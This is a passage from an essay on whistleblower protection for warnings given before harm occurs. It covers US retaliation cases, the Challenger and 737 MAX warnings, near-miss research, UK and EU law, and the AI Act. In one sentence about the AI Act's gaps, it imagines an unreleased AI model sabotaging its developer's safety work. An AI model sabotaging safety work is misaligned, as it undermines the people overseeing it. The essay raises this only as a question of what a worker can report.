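The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and several neighbouring states, rejected Jordan's claim. In *Jordan v. Alternative Resources Corp* (2006), Judge Niemeyer wrote that an employee must reasonably believe a violation "has happened or is in progress". One remark was not enough, and Jordan had alleged nothing to suggest that "a plan was in motion" to create a hostile environment.

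Niemeyer contrasted this with an earlier case, *Navy Federal*, in which managers had secretly begun building a false record against an employee so that they could fire her for complaining of discrimination. The court had protected a supervisor who refused to take part, even though the managers had not yet fired the employee. That supervisor could point to steps already under way, while Jordan could only say what might follow if his colleague kept making such remarks.

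Jordan objected that the law encouraged workers to report harassment early, and that few would do so "if they knew they could be fired for their efforts". An employer can sometimes escape liability for harassment by showing that the victim unreasonably failed to report it. Judge King, dissenting, called this a "Catch-22" in which workers could either report at their peril or keep quiet and endure the abuse. The majority replied that this stated the dilemma too abstractly, and that a policy of preventing discrimination could coexist with a reasonableness test. The full court then split 5–5 on whether to rehear the case, which left the decision in place.

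The *Jordan* rule lasted nine years. In September 2010 Reya Boyer-Liberto, a black waitress at a hotel in Ocean City, Maryland, reported that a restaurant manager had threatened her job and used the same racial slur against her on two consecutive days. The hotel fired her within a week. A trial judge relied on *Jordan* to reject her claims, and a three-judge appeals panel upheld that ruling.

In 2015 the full Fourth Circuit ruled for the employee in *Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau Corporation* and overruled *Jordan* wherever the two decisions conflicted. The ruling protects an employee who reports a single incident that is physically threatening or humiliating, even if that incident does not itself create a hostile environment. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had told the court that employers cannot effectively prevent hostile environments without such complaints. Judge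 King wrote the opinion, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Itself*. Outten & Golden's *Retaliation Claims Harder to Ditch After 4th Circ. Ruling* reports that the vote on retaliation was 14–1 and that Judge Niemeyer, the lone dissenter, warned of widespread litigation.

Under the new rule, the employee does not have to predict whether the abuse will continue. A court can judge the severity of a past incident much more easily than it can judge evidence of a plan. This suits harassment, where the first incident is a warning. It would help less with a danger that gives no warning before it causes serious harm.

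### Fraud that has not happened yet

The Fourth Circuit also applied the language of *Jordan* to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. In *Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008), the court required a reasonable belief that a violation had occurred or was in progress. It rejected the claim of a training manager who feared that his employer, the drug company Wyeth, would miss a compliance deadline and conceal the failure.

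In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in Sarbanes-Oxley cases, held that the act also protects a report of a violation that has not yet happened, if the employee reasonably believes it is likely to. An accountant who finds a false figure in a draft financial report can therefore be protected for objecting before the company publishes it, while under *Livingston* the accountant would have to argue that the fraud had already begun.

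*Boyer-Liberto* did not clearly resolve this disagreement. The court kept the requirement that a violation be complete or in progress, but changed what counts as reasonable grounds for thinking a hostile environment is forming. The Board's position is closer to the Federal Circuit's rule in *Reid* on imminent violations.

### Florida separates timing from proof

Florida's 1991 private-sector law closely resembles New York's old one, except that it does not require a danger. It protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, an employer practice "which is in violation of a law, rule, or regulation". Florida's appeals courts disagreed for more than a decade about whether this requires an actual violation. In *Aery* (2013), the Fourth District borrowed the Title VII test and accepted a good-faith, objectively reasonable belief that the practice was illegal. The Second District required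 an actual violation in *Kearns* (2015), and the First and Fifth Districts later sided with it.

The state's highest court settled the conflict on May 28, 2026, in the case of Clint Gessner, a welder mechanic at a Gulf Power plant in Pensacola. He said the company had fired him for objecting to hazards, including coal dust and repairs to hydrogen lines while turbines were running. Gulf Power said it had fired him, after several formal reprimands, for using racially disparaging language at a meeting.

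In *Gessner v. Southern Company*, the Florida Supreme Court rejected the reasonable-belief test because the statute does not mention the employee's state of mind. But the majority also rejected any requirement that the violation be complete. It held that the practice must be unlawful "by definition", and gave the example of a worker fired on the spot for refusing to dump hazardous waste in a waterway. The law protects that worker even if nobody ever dumps the waste, because dumping it would be a crime.

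Four of the six participating justices joined this reasoning. Chief Justice Muñiz agreed that Gessner should lose but did not want to decide what happens when an employee objects to conduct that has not yet occurred. Gessner's case involved only completed conduct, and Muñiz doubted that an employer could "correct" something that did not yet exist. A later court might therefore treat the majority's statements about future violations as not fully settled.

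The ruling requires the worker to prove an actual violation. If the barrels held only water, and no other law forbade pouring it out, he would have no claim, however sincerely he believed they held waste. Gessner lost because he had shown only that he believed the hazards were illegal.

Gessner might have done better by relying on the federal duty to remove recognised hazards, which the US Supreme Court had cited in *Whirlpool*. A danger can violate such a general duty even if no detailed rule covers it. But Gessner had not explained how his concerns met the duty's conditions, and he did not pursue the argument in the Supreme Court. The duty would also be hard to apply to a new hazard that neither the employer nor its industry had recognised.

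The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Florida Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Private Sector Whistleblower's Act Claims* (2026), says the decision gives employers "greater clarity and predictability". It gives much less of either to the worker beside the waterway, who must decide whether to report the barrels before anyone has tested them. In New York, he would need only reasonable grounds for thinking they held waste.

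## 1985 to 2018: Warnings before disasters, and the count of false alarms

One reason to protect a worker who reports barrels beside a waterway before anyone has tested them is that insiders often see a danger while someone can still prevent the harm. Another is that checking a warning usually costs much less than an accident, so the law can accept many mistaken warnings for the sake of a few correct ones.

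If a check costs $1 million and an accident costs $1 billion, checking saves money on average when more than one check in a thousand prevents an accident. That rate depends on what share of warnings are correct and how often somebody acts on the correct ones in time. Two well-documented cases, from the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX, show that both are hard to measure.

### Boisjoly and the shuttle's seals

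Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. In December 1982 NASA concluded that it could not always rely on the second ring, and it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Three months later it waived its own requirement for a backup, according to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

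In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its seals at 53°F, the coldest launch yet, and hot gas got past the first O-ring in both boosters. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring springs back. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that Thiokol's engineering managers considered the results too sensitive to release. NASA did not see them until July.

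In June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had never sealed. Gas had eaten 0.171 inches into the rubber, almost twice the predicted maximum of 0.090. The second ring had eroded somewhat but held.

On July 31, Boisjoly wrote a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering (reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*). He worried most about the field joints between the main booster segments, where the second ring was less dependable than in the nozzle. If a first ring failed there, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team with authority to fix the problem. His manager signed the memo in agreement and stamped it "company private".

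Nobody had been hurt yet, and only the seals had been damaged. Boisjoly didn't mention cold in the memo, although at reviews in February he had blamed low temperature for the January leak. His "jump ball" was the chance of disaster once a first ring had failed, and he didn't estimate the overall chance of losing a shuttle.

Thiokol responded by forming a team in August, but the members soon complained that the company was giving them too little help, and one manager's October report began with the word "HELP!" Meanwhile, Thiokol and NASA's booster managers had told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. Five more shuttle flights returned safely. In mid-January 1986, anyone judging the memo by results could have called it a false alarm.

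On January 27, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. NASA's booster managers objected during a teleconference. They asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Lund at first backed his engineers but changed his mind after a more senior executive told him to put on his "management hat". "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", Lund later testified. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

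The engineers could not have met that standard of proof. Five of the six field joints held that morning, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, remarked that even a prediction that every joint would fail would have been wrong.

A law that protects whistleblowers only after harm has happened would not have covered Boisjoly's July memo, and one that requires an actual violation probably would not have either. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who investigated three of the most controversial apparent rule violations before the accident and found that all of them were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". NASA's booster managers did break a reporting requirement when they failed to tell the shuttle programme's managers about a formal restriction on launches, but Boisjoly's memo was not about that. He did not allege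 any violation, so a law protecting people who reasonably believe there was one would not have helped him either.

Boisjoly's memo fits the danger standard well. He named a part and described how it could fail, he had physical evidence, and the next launch was weeks away. Likelihood was his weakest point under the *Chambers* factors, as it would be for the engineer with the pathogen results. But he could not have used the federal danger standard, because in 1985 it covered government employees and not contractors' staff.

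It is much less clear that protection would have saved the crew. Boisjoly had already spoken up repeatedly, and the managers who heard him overruled him. A stronger law might have encouraged someone to appeal to someone more senior. The shuttle programme's top managers did not know that the engineers had opposed the launch. Robert Ebeling, who wrote the "HELP!" report, told the commission that he had thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors but had said so "not to the right people".

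Boisjoly read his memo to the commission in February 1986, after the deaths. He later lectured on recovering from "a destroyed career" and being blackballed by the industry. Even a law that protects whistleblowers only after harm has happened might have covered his testimony.

### Why a safe landing proves little

NASA's managers were confident because every shuttle had come home, even though seals had eroded on flight after flight. Feynman called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return persuaded managers that the next flight was less dangerous.

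Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, ran experiments on how people judge decisions that lead to near-misses. In one, business students, NASA staff and space contractors assessed a fictional manager who had rushed the development of an unmanned spacecraft and had not followed up an engineer's concern about its design. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome differed. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw ruined it, and in a third the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. Participants judged the manager whose craft survived by luck much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

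In another experiment, participants decided each day whether to drive a rover across Mars. A forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe storm, and driving through one carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. The experimenters told only one of the two groups that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the other.

Both groups put the risk of failure at 40%, so the drivers had not taken the rover's survival of several storms as evidence that it was sturdy. The earlier escapes had made people more comfortable with the danger without changing their estimate of it. Nobody stood to lose a real rover, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a launch decision.

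The effect of a near miss also depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. An earlier study by the same three researchers found that professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after narrowly escaping a flood or hurricane, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

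An insider's report can show that an apparent success was a near miss. Most people at NASA considered the April 1985 flight a success, but Boisjoly told his managers that one of its joints had been down to its last seal. If a law protects reports only after harm has happened, a report like his is unprotected until the danger it describes causes harm.

### Pierson and the 737 factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX. In early 2018, late parts had caused a backlog, and Boeing was raising production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month. Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, told a House committee that the number of jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times the normal level, planned overtime more than doubled, and recorded quality problems increased by over 30%.

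On June 9, 2018, Pierson told Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, by email that he feared the factory was "inadvertently imbedding safety hazard(s)" into its aircraft. He recommended shutting down the line until workers could catch up safely. At a meeting on July 18, he said the military had stopped operations over less serious concerns, and by his account Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson retired voluntarily on August 1, so the case involves no alleged dismissal.

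Pausing production would have been expensive. Boeing made an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, or $624 million to $780 million a month at the higher production rate, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. A pause would have delayed that income rather than eliminated it, but acting on this warning would still have cost far more than investigating it.

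Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, more than four months after the email, killing all 189 people on board. Pierson then contacted Boeing's chief executive, its lawyers and finally its board. On February 14, 2019, a company lawyer told him that Boeing had found nothing to suggest embedded quality or safety problems. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, killing 157.

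The evidence doesn't show that Pierson predicted the crashes. The committee's staff blamed flaws in the aircraft's design, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The central design flaw was in MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes a finding by Indonesia's investigators that MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a flaw that even a perfectly built MAX would have had.

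Pierson replied that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS in both crashes, and he asked why sensors on nearly new aircraft had failed. In the Lion Air crash, the sensor that misled MCAS was a replacement, not the original from Renton. Mechanics had fitted it days earlier, and it was wrong by 21 degrees, as Bellamy (2019) reported. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Pierson is right that the original sensor had also failed, which is why the airline replaced it, but that failure has a much weaker link to the crash.

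The Ethiopian case is more contested. In their 2022 final report, Ethiopia's investigators traced the bad sensor data to electrical faults dating from production. The US National Transportation Safety Board rejected that finding and concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. The board had earlier told Pierson that his concerns were outside its role in the investigations.

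Pierson may still have been right about the factory. Tired workers and skipped checks are hazards whether or not they caused these two accidents. Under a reasonable-belief test, his claim to protection would not depend on what investigators later found.

A realised-harm trigger would not have protected the June email. An actual-violation rule would have required Pierson to connect the disorder to a specific breach, such as a failure to follow the manufacturer's FAA-approved quality procedures. The aviation whistleblower statute, which is limited to violations, would have raised a similar difficulty. The danger standard fits better, but his warning was less specific than Boisjoly's. He could point to a particular factory and alarming figures but not to a particular defect, so an employer would probably have called the danger ill-defined.

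Another Boeing employee, an engineer, raised a concern closer to the design problem. The engineer had pressed the company to give the 737 synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates speed from other data when the normal instruments fail and can also help reveal a faulty sensor. According to the committee's report, an internal complaint alleged that managers rejected the idea three times because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. In a 2020 letter to a Senate committee, the engineer claimed that a manager had argued in 2015 that "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

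The committee's staff said only that the system might have helped the Lion Air crew work out what was wrong. The engineer's warning still shows clearly how the triggers differ. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft's certification complied with FAA regulations. If so, a report about the missing system would not have met an actual-violation rule, and only the danger standard would have covered it.

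Even the first MAX crash did not settle how dangerous the aircraft was. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports that an FAA analysis after that crash projected "as many as 15 future crashes" over the life of the fleet. The agency believed that an emergency directive issued within days of the crash was enough, and it grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

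### The warnings nobody hears about

After a disaster, investigators read old emails and memos and often find a warning. Nobody searches them this way when nothing goes wrong. Suppose engineers give 1,000 serious warnings and ten disasters follow, each preceded by one of those warnings. An inquiry into the disasters would find a warning every time, and it would find the same if the engineers had given 20 warnings or 100,000.

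The two cases therefore show that insiders can see a danger early, but they can't show how often a worried insider is right. Choosing cases by their outcome tends to make warnings look more reliable than they are.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because when a company heeds a correct warning and repairs the fault, there is no accident and usually no public record. If Boeing had stopped the line in June 2018 and found a dangerous wiring fault, few people would have heard of Pierson. If Thiokol had redesigned the joint in 1985, critics might have called the redesign an expensive overreaction.

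The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch also made a selection error. The night before the flight, they compared temperatures only for flights with seal damage and saw no pattern. The commission added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. A fair test of early warnings likewise needs to include warnings that were not followed by disaster.

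### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, commissioned one of the few attempts to count mistaken warnings. Its first collection of case studies, published in 2001, covered "a selection of occupational, public health and environmental hazards", according to the introduction to its second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Nearly all of those hazards had turned out to be real, so critics could object that the collection left out false alarms.

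*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the second volume, reviewed 88 cases that somebody had described as unnecessary regulation. The cases had come from a search of the policy literature, supplemented by interviews with experts on regulation. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted to prevent a harm and later evidence showed that the action had been unnecessary.

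Only four of the 88 passed. One was the US vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against a fungal disease of maize, southern corn leaf blight. Hansen and Tickner put the other 84 into several groups:

- The risk was real after all.
- The science was still unsettled.
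- Someone had raised an alarm, but no government had regulated.
- The critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for instance by considering one kind of harm and ignoring others.
- The regulation had reduced one risk and increased another.

Four of the 88 cases, or about 4.5%, were false alarms, but that figure can't be used as the error rate for warnings in general, because the 88 cases were a list of disputed regulations, not a sample of all warnings. Most mistaken warnings never reach a legislature, and the definition excluded any that did not lead to regulation. An engineer who wrongly reported a cracked part, and whose employer checked and found nothing, could not appear in the count. Some of the unsettled cases, which are not counted as false alarms, may also yet prove false.

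The critics had every reason to choose strong examples of false alarms, and most of their examples failed. That weakens the claim that governments constantly regulate imaginary dangers. But PreventionWeb's summary of the agency's report goes too far in concluding from the four clear cases that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", because a regulation against a real risk can still cost more than it saves.

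False alarms can also do harm. The vaccine used in the swine flu campaign gave some recipients a rare nerve disorder, and some of them died. People may also stop listening after too many alarms. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found no such "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina when Hurricane Fran threatened the state in 1996, after Hurricane Bertha had missed it earlier that year. That result is reassuring, but it covers one false alarm in one season and doesn't show what would happen at a company after fifty.

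None of the four was an employee's report about an employer, so the review cannot show how many such reports are mistaken. It also provides no evidence about deliberate or careless false reports.

### Reports from flights that landed safely

American aviation has a system for collecting warnings before an accident. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United alerted its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

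The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report a hazard or a mistake even if nobody was hurt. NASA runs the system, because few pilots would confess an error to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database, and they alert the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards.

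The FAA also offers limited immunity to pilots who break a rule and file a report within ten days. The agency may still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

This limits what the regulator can do to people who report their own mistakes but, unlike whistleblower protection, does not stop an airline from dismissing an employee who reports the airline's mistakes. Confidentiality gives some practical protection against dismissal, but only while the employer cannot guess who wrote the report.

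By the late 2010s NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year. This volume shows that many people will report hazards before anyone is hurt if reporting is safe and easy, and that an organisation can sort through the reports without treating each one as an emergency. It does not show how many accidents the reports prevented or, because people choose what to report, how common a hazard is. A sudden rise in reports about one runway might mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots have started talking about it.

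The immunity works in the opposite way to a realised-harm trigger. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway by mistake can qualify for it if they notice in time and climb away, but not if the mistake ends in an accident.

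## 1998 to 2026: Britain and the European Union protect reports of likely harm

In Britain, the law protects workers in almost any industry who report a danger before it causes an accident. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which took full effect in July 1999, added a list of protected subjects to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The list includes danger to anyone's health or safety, crimes, failures to comply with a legal obligation and damage to the environment. It covers each subject whether the problem is past, present or only "likely".

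The item on safety covers dangerous practices even if they are lawful, as the US danger standard does for federal employees. Unlike that standard, it does not require the danger to be "substantial and specific", and a danger to one person is enough. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger and, since a 2013 amendment, that reporting it is in the public interest.

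British judges still expect some detail. In *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), an employee told her company that certain contracts were missing and that this put patients at risk, but she did not explain how. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that a bare assertion of risk did not count as disclosing "information". It also accepted that someone with her position and knowledge could not reasonably have believed that the missing contracts put patients at risk.

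### Kraus and the meaning of "likely"

The firm Penna supplied Mr Kraus as a consultant to its client Syltone for a reorganisation. He advised a Syltone director that the company's planned redundancies could breach employment law and expose it to unfair dismissal claims, according to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*. Syltone ended the arrangement, citing his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm.

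The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected his claim in November 2003. It held that a breach is "likely" only if it is more probable than not. Kraus had believed at most in "the possibility or the risk of a breach", depending on what Syltone eventually did. The ruling disadvantages anyone who gives advice early. While a company's plans are unsettled, it can still easily change them, but nobody can yet say that it will probably break the law.

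According to CaseMine's online commentary *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*, the tribunal took its definition partly from *Bailey v Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited*, a 1984 Court of Appeal case about heavy lifting. The court applied a law against making anyone lift a load "so heavy as to be likely to cause injury". Lord Justice May, one of the judges, accepted that there was clearly a risk of injury but could not call injury likely.

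British judges still apply *Kraus*. In *Ian Ritson v Milan Babic Architects Limited* (2024), an architect had warned his employer in April 2020 that staff could not keep working while the government was paying their wages under its pandemic furlough scheme. The company made him redundant a week later. He told the tribunal he had been concerned that his employer might ask other staff to break the rules too, and the appeal judge called this a "mere possibility or risk" that fell short of the standard. The outcome also depended on the original tribunal's findings that Ritson was not thinking of the public interest when he sent the messages and that redundancy was the real reason for his dismissal.

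### Babula and reasonable belief

The worker's belief does not have to be correct. Mr Babula, an American lecturer at Waltham Forest College in London, took over a business course in May 2004. Students told him that his predecessor had spent lessons teaching religion, divided the class into Muslim and non-Muslim groups, and said he wished for a September 11-style attack in London. Babula reported this to the CIA and the FBI, told the college so in writing, and then went to the London police on the agencies' advice. He later claimed that the college had dismissed him for making the report.

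Babula thought his predecessor had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred. The tribunal chairman decided that the facts showed, at worst, incitement to religious hatred, which was not yet a crime in 2004. *Kraus* had also held that workers cannot rely on a reasonable belief in a legal obligation that does not exist. The chairman considered himself bound by that part of the ruling and rejected the claim, although he thought it had been reasonable for an American to call the CIA and the FBI.

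In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal ruled for Babula and overturned that part of *Kraus*. Employees who were wrong could still rely on the law if their belief was reasonable and they acted in good faith, which the statute then required, according to *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, a summary by the trade union law firm Thompsons. Lord Justice Wall thought it "unrealistic" to expect people in factories, shops and offices to know the criminal law in detail, according to Mondaq's *Protection when whistle blows but no foul*.

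This is the opposite of New York's decision in *Bordell*, where a health physicist lost because his employer had not broken any rule. A tribunal must also consider what the worker actually thought. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that a tribunal had erred in law by substituting its own view for findings about the claimant's state of mind.

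### A 2% chance of catastrophe

Under *Babula*, a worker may be mistaken but must still believe that the event is likely. Suppose the engineer with the pathogen results works in London and puts the chance that somebody will use the model in an attack at 2%, with 10,000 deaths if that happens, for an expected toll of 200 deaths. If a tribunal applied the *Kraus* definition to the attack, the warning would not be protected, however good the evidence for the 2% figure. A colleague who put the chance at 60% on reasonable grounds would be protected even if the true figure was 2%. The number of people who might die makes no difference under this definition, and an expert who gives an honest low estimate is penalised for it.

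The engineer has a good reply to *Bailey*, where the statutory test was whether injury was likely. Under the whistleblower law, the test is whether someone's health or safety is likely to be "endangered", and a person exposed to a small risk of death is arguably in danger already. On this reading, the engineer needs to show only that the release will probably expose people to the risk, not that an attack will probably follow.

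An employer would answer that nobody is in danger until an attacker decides to use the model, and that this is unlikely. *Kraus* and *Ritson* don't resolve this, because both concerned breaches of legal obligations, not dangers to health. The engineer's reading fits the words of the statute better, but someone deciding whether to risk a job can't be sure that a tribunal would adopt it.

### The EU Directive covers breaches, not danger

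The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. It covers breaches that have occurred and potential breaches that are very likely to occur, and a reasonable suspicion can be enough. "Very likely" sounds stricter than the British "likely", although the Directive does not define it as a percentage.

Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, explain in a guide to the Directive that protection does not depend on whether an investigation confirms the breach. People need reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that their information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. The Directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers as well as employees. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove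 that the punishment had nothing to do with the report.

The Directive covers a narrower range of subjects than British law. It lists areas of EU law, such as product safety, transport safety, nuclear safety, public health and data protection, and a report must concern a breach in one of them. Attempts to evade the purpose of these laws also count as breaches. The Directive does not protect reports of a danger that involves no such breach, however serious, but a member state may protect them in its own law.

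Danger matters mainly when someone wants to go public. A worker can report inside the company or to a national authority, in either order or both at once. Speaking to the press is different, and the Directive protects it in two situations:

- The person has already reported, and the company or authority has not taken appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months.
- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or fail because of collusion.

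An imminent danger therefore lets someone skip the earlier steps, but the disclosure must still be about a breach. The Directive would not protect an engineer who told a newspaper about an imminent danger that involved no breach of EU law. Koivula and Koch add that member states have written this part of the Directive into national law in different ways, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

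The Directive's focus on breaches helps workers who warn of improbable disasters, because "very likely" describes the breach, not the harm. If EU law requires a company to test a product and the company skips the test, it has already broken the law, whether the chance of disaster is 50% or one in a thousand. A worker who reports the missing test doesn't have to estimate that chance. How much the Directive helps AI employees therefore depends on which precautions the law requires of AI companies.

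### Breaches of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Directive has applied to reports of violations of the Act since August 2, 2026. Before then, AI workers had to fit their reports into an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The EU amended the AI Act a few weeks before that date but did not delay the whistleblower rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. It postponed most of the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Someone who works on a high-risk system can already report infringements of the Act, but failing to meet a postponed requirement is not an infringement until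 that requirement applies.

Staff at the companies that build the largest models are in a better position. The chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, has applied since August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. The employee does not have to wait until the model has been stolen to report this.

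If the engineer's employer planned to release the pathogen model in Europe without assessing the risk, the engineer could report a likely breach of Article 55. The case would be harder if the company had assessed the risk, added some safeguards and judged them sufficient. The engineer would then need reasonable grounds to believe that the safeguards fell short of what the law requires, not just of what a careful person would want.

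Some warnings may fall outside the Act. Koivula and Koch find it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from internal deployment (a company's use of a model it has not released). A researcher could have excellent evidence that an unreleased model was sabotaging the company's safety work and still not know whether there was a breach to report.

Under the Act's new rules on sexual images, a missing precaution can itself be a breach. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from marketing AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the ban also covers systems not designed for this if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. An employee who finds before launch that such a system lacks reasonable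 safeguards can therefore report a likely breach before anyone has made an image with it.

The Directive protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. It does not protect an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract, even if the company sells the model in Europe. British law may protect British workers instead, because it applies whether the legal obligation in question is British or foreign. An engineer in London who reasonably believes that the company will probably break the AI Act can therefore rely on British protection.

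### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European Commission opened a reporting channel for breaches of the AI Act on November 24, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, runs the channel. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. Users must have a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or certain other AI systems.

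The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations" of the Act. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Members of the public and others without a professional connection can use a separate complaints tool.

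The channel accepted reports about the AI Act for eight months before the Directive protected the people who made them from retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) noted at the launch that this protection would begin only on August 2, 2026. Until then, people whose reports did not also concern an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety, had to rely on their employer not finding out that they had reported.

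Before the launch, Koivula and Koch expected that people would probably be able to report directly to EU authorities but would have the strongest protection if they went through a national authority. The words "harmful practices" could also mislead people into thinking that the Directive protects any report of harm. It does not protect someone who reports a dangerous but lawful practice, even though the AI Office can read the message.

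### Why a "serious incident" needs harm

The AI Act also requires companies to report "serious incidents", and here the trigger is much stricter. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
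- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition includes breaches of fundamental rights that involve no physical injury, but it covers only results that have already followed from an incident. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

This definition does not limit what employees can report. If a test shows that a model's safeguards fail but nobody has been hurt, the developer has no serious incident to report. But the test result may be evidence that the developer is not mitigating systemic risk as Article 55 requires, and an employee with reasonable grounds for believing so can report that to the authorities. If the model later causes a death and the developer conceals it, the employee can report the concealment as a second breach.

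## 2019 to 2021: Economists test loose and strict protection

A trigger based on harm, like the one in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, has the clear advantage that an authority can check whether somebody has died. Claims that somebody was going to die are often impossible to check.

An employee risks little by making a forecast that nobody can refute. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work could send the regulator an alarming letter. Firing them soon afterwards would then look like retaliation, especially under the 90-day presumption that Ganz and Koch recommend, so the employer might keep a bad worker or pay a settlement. If officials receive many such letters, they may take all of them less seriously, including the true ones. Loose protection could therefore produce more reports but leave the public less safe.

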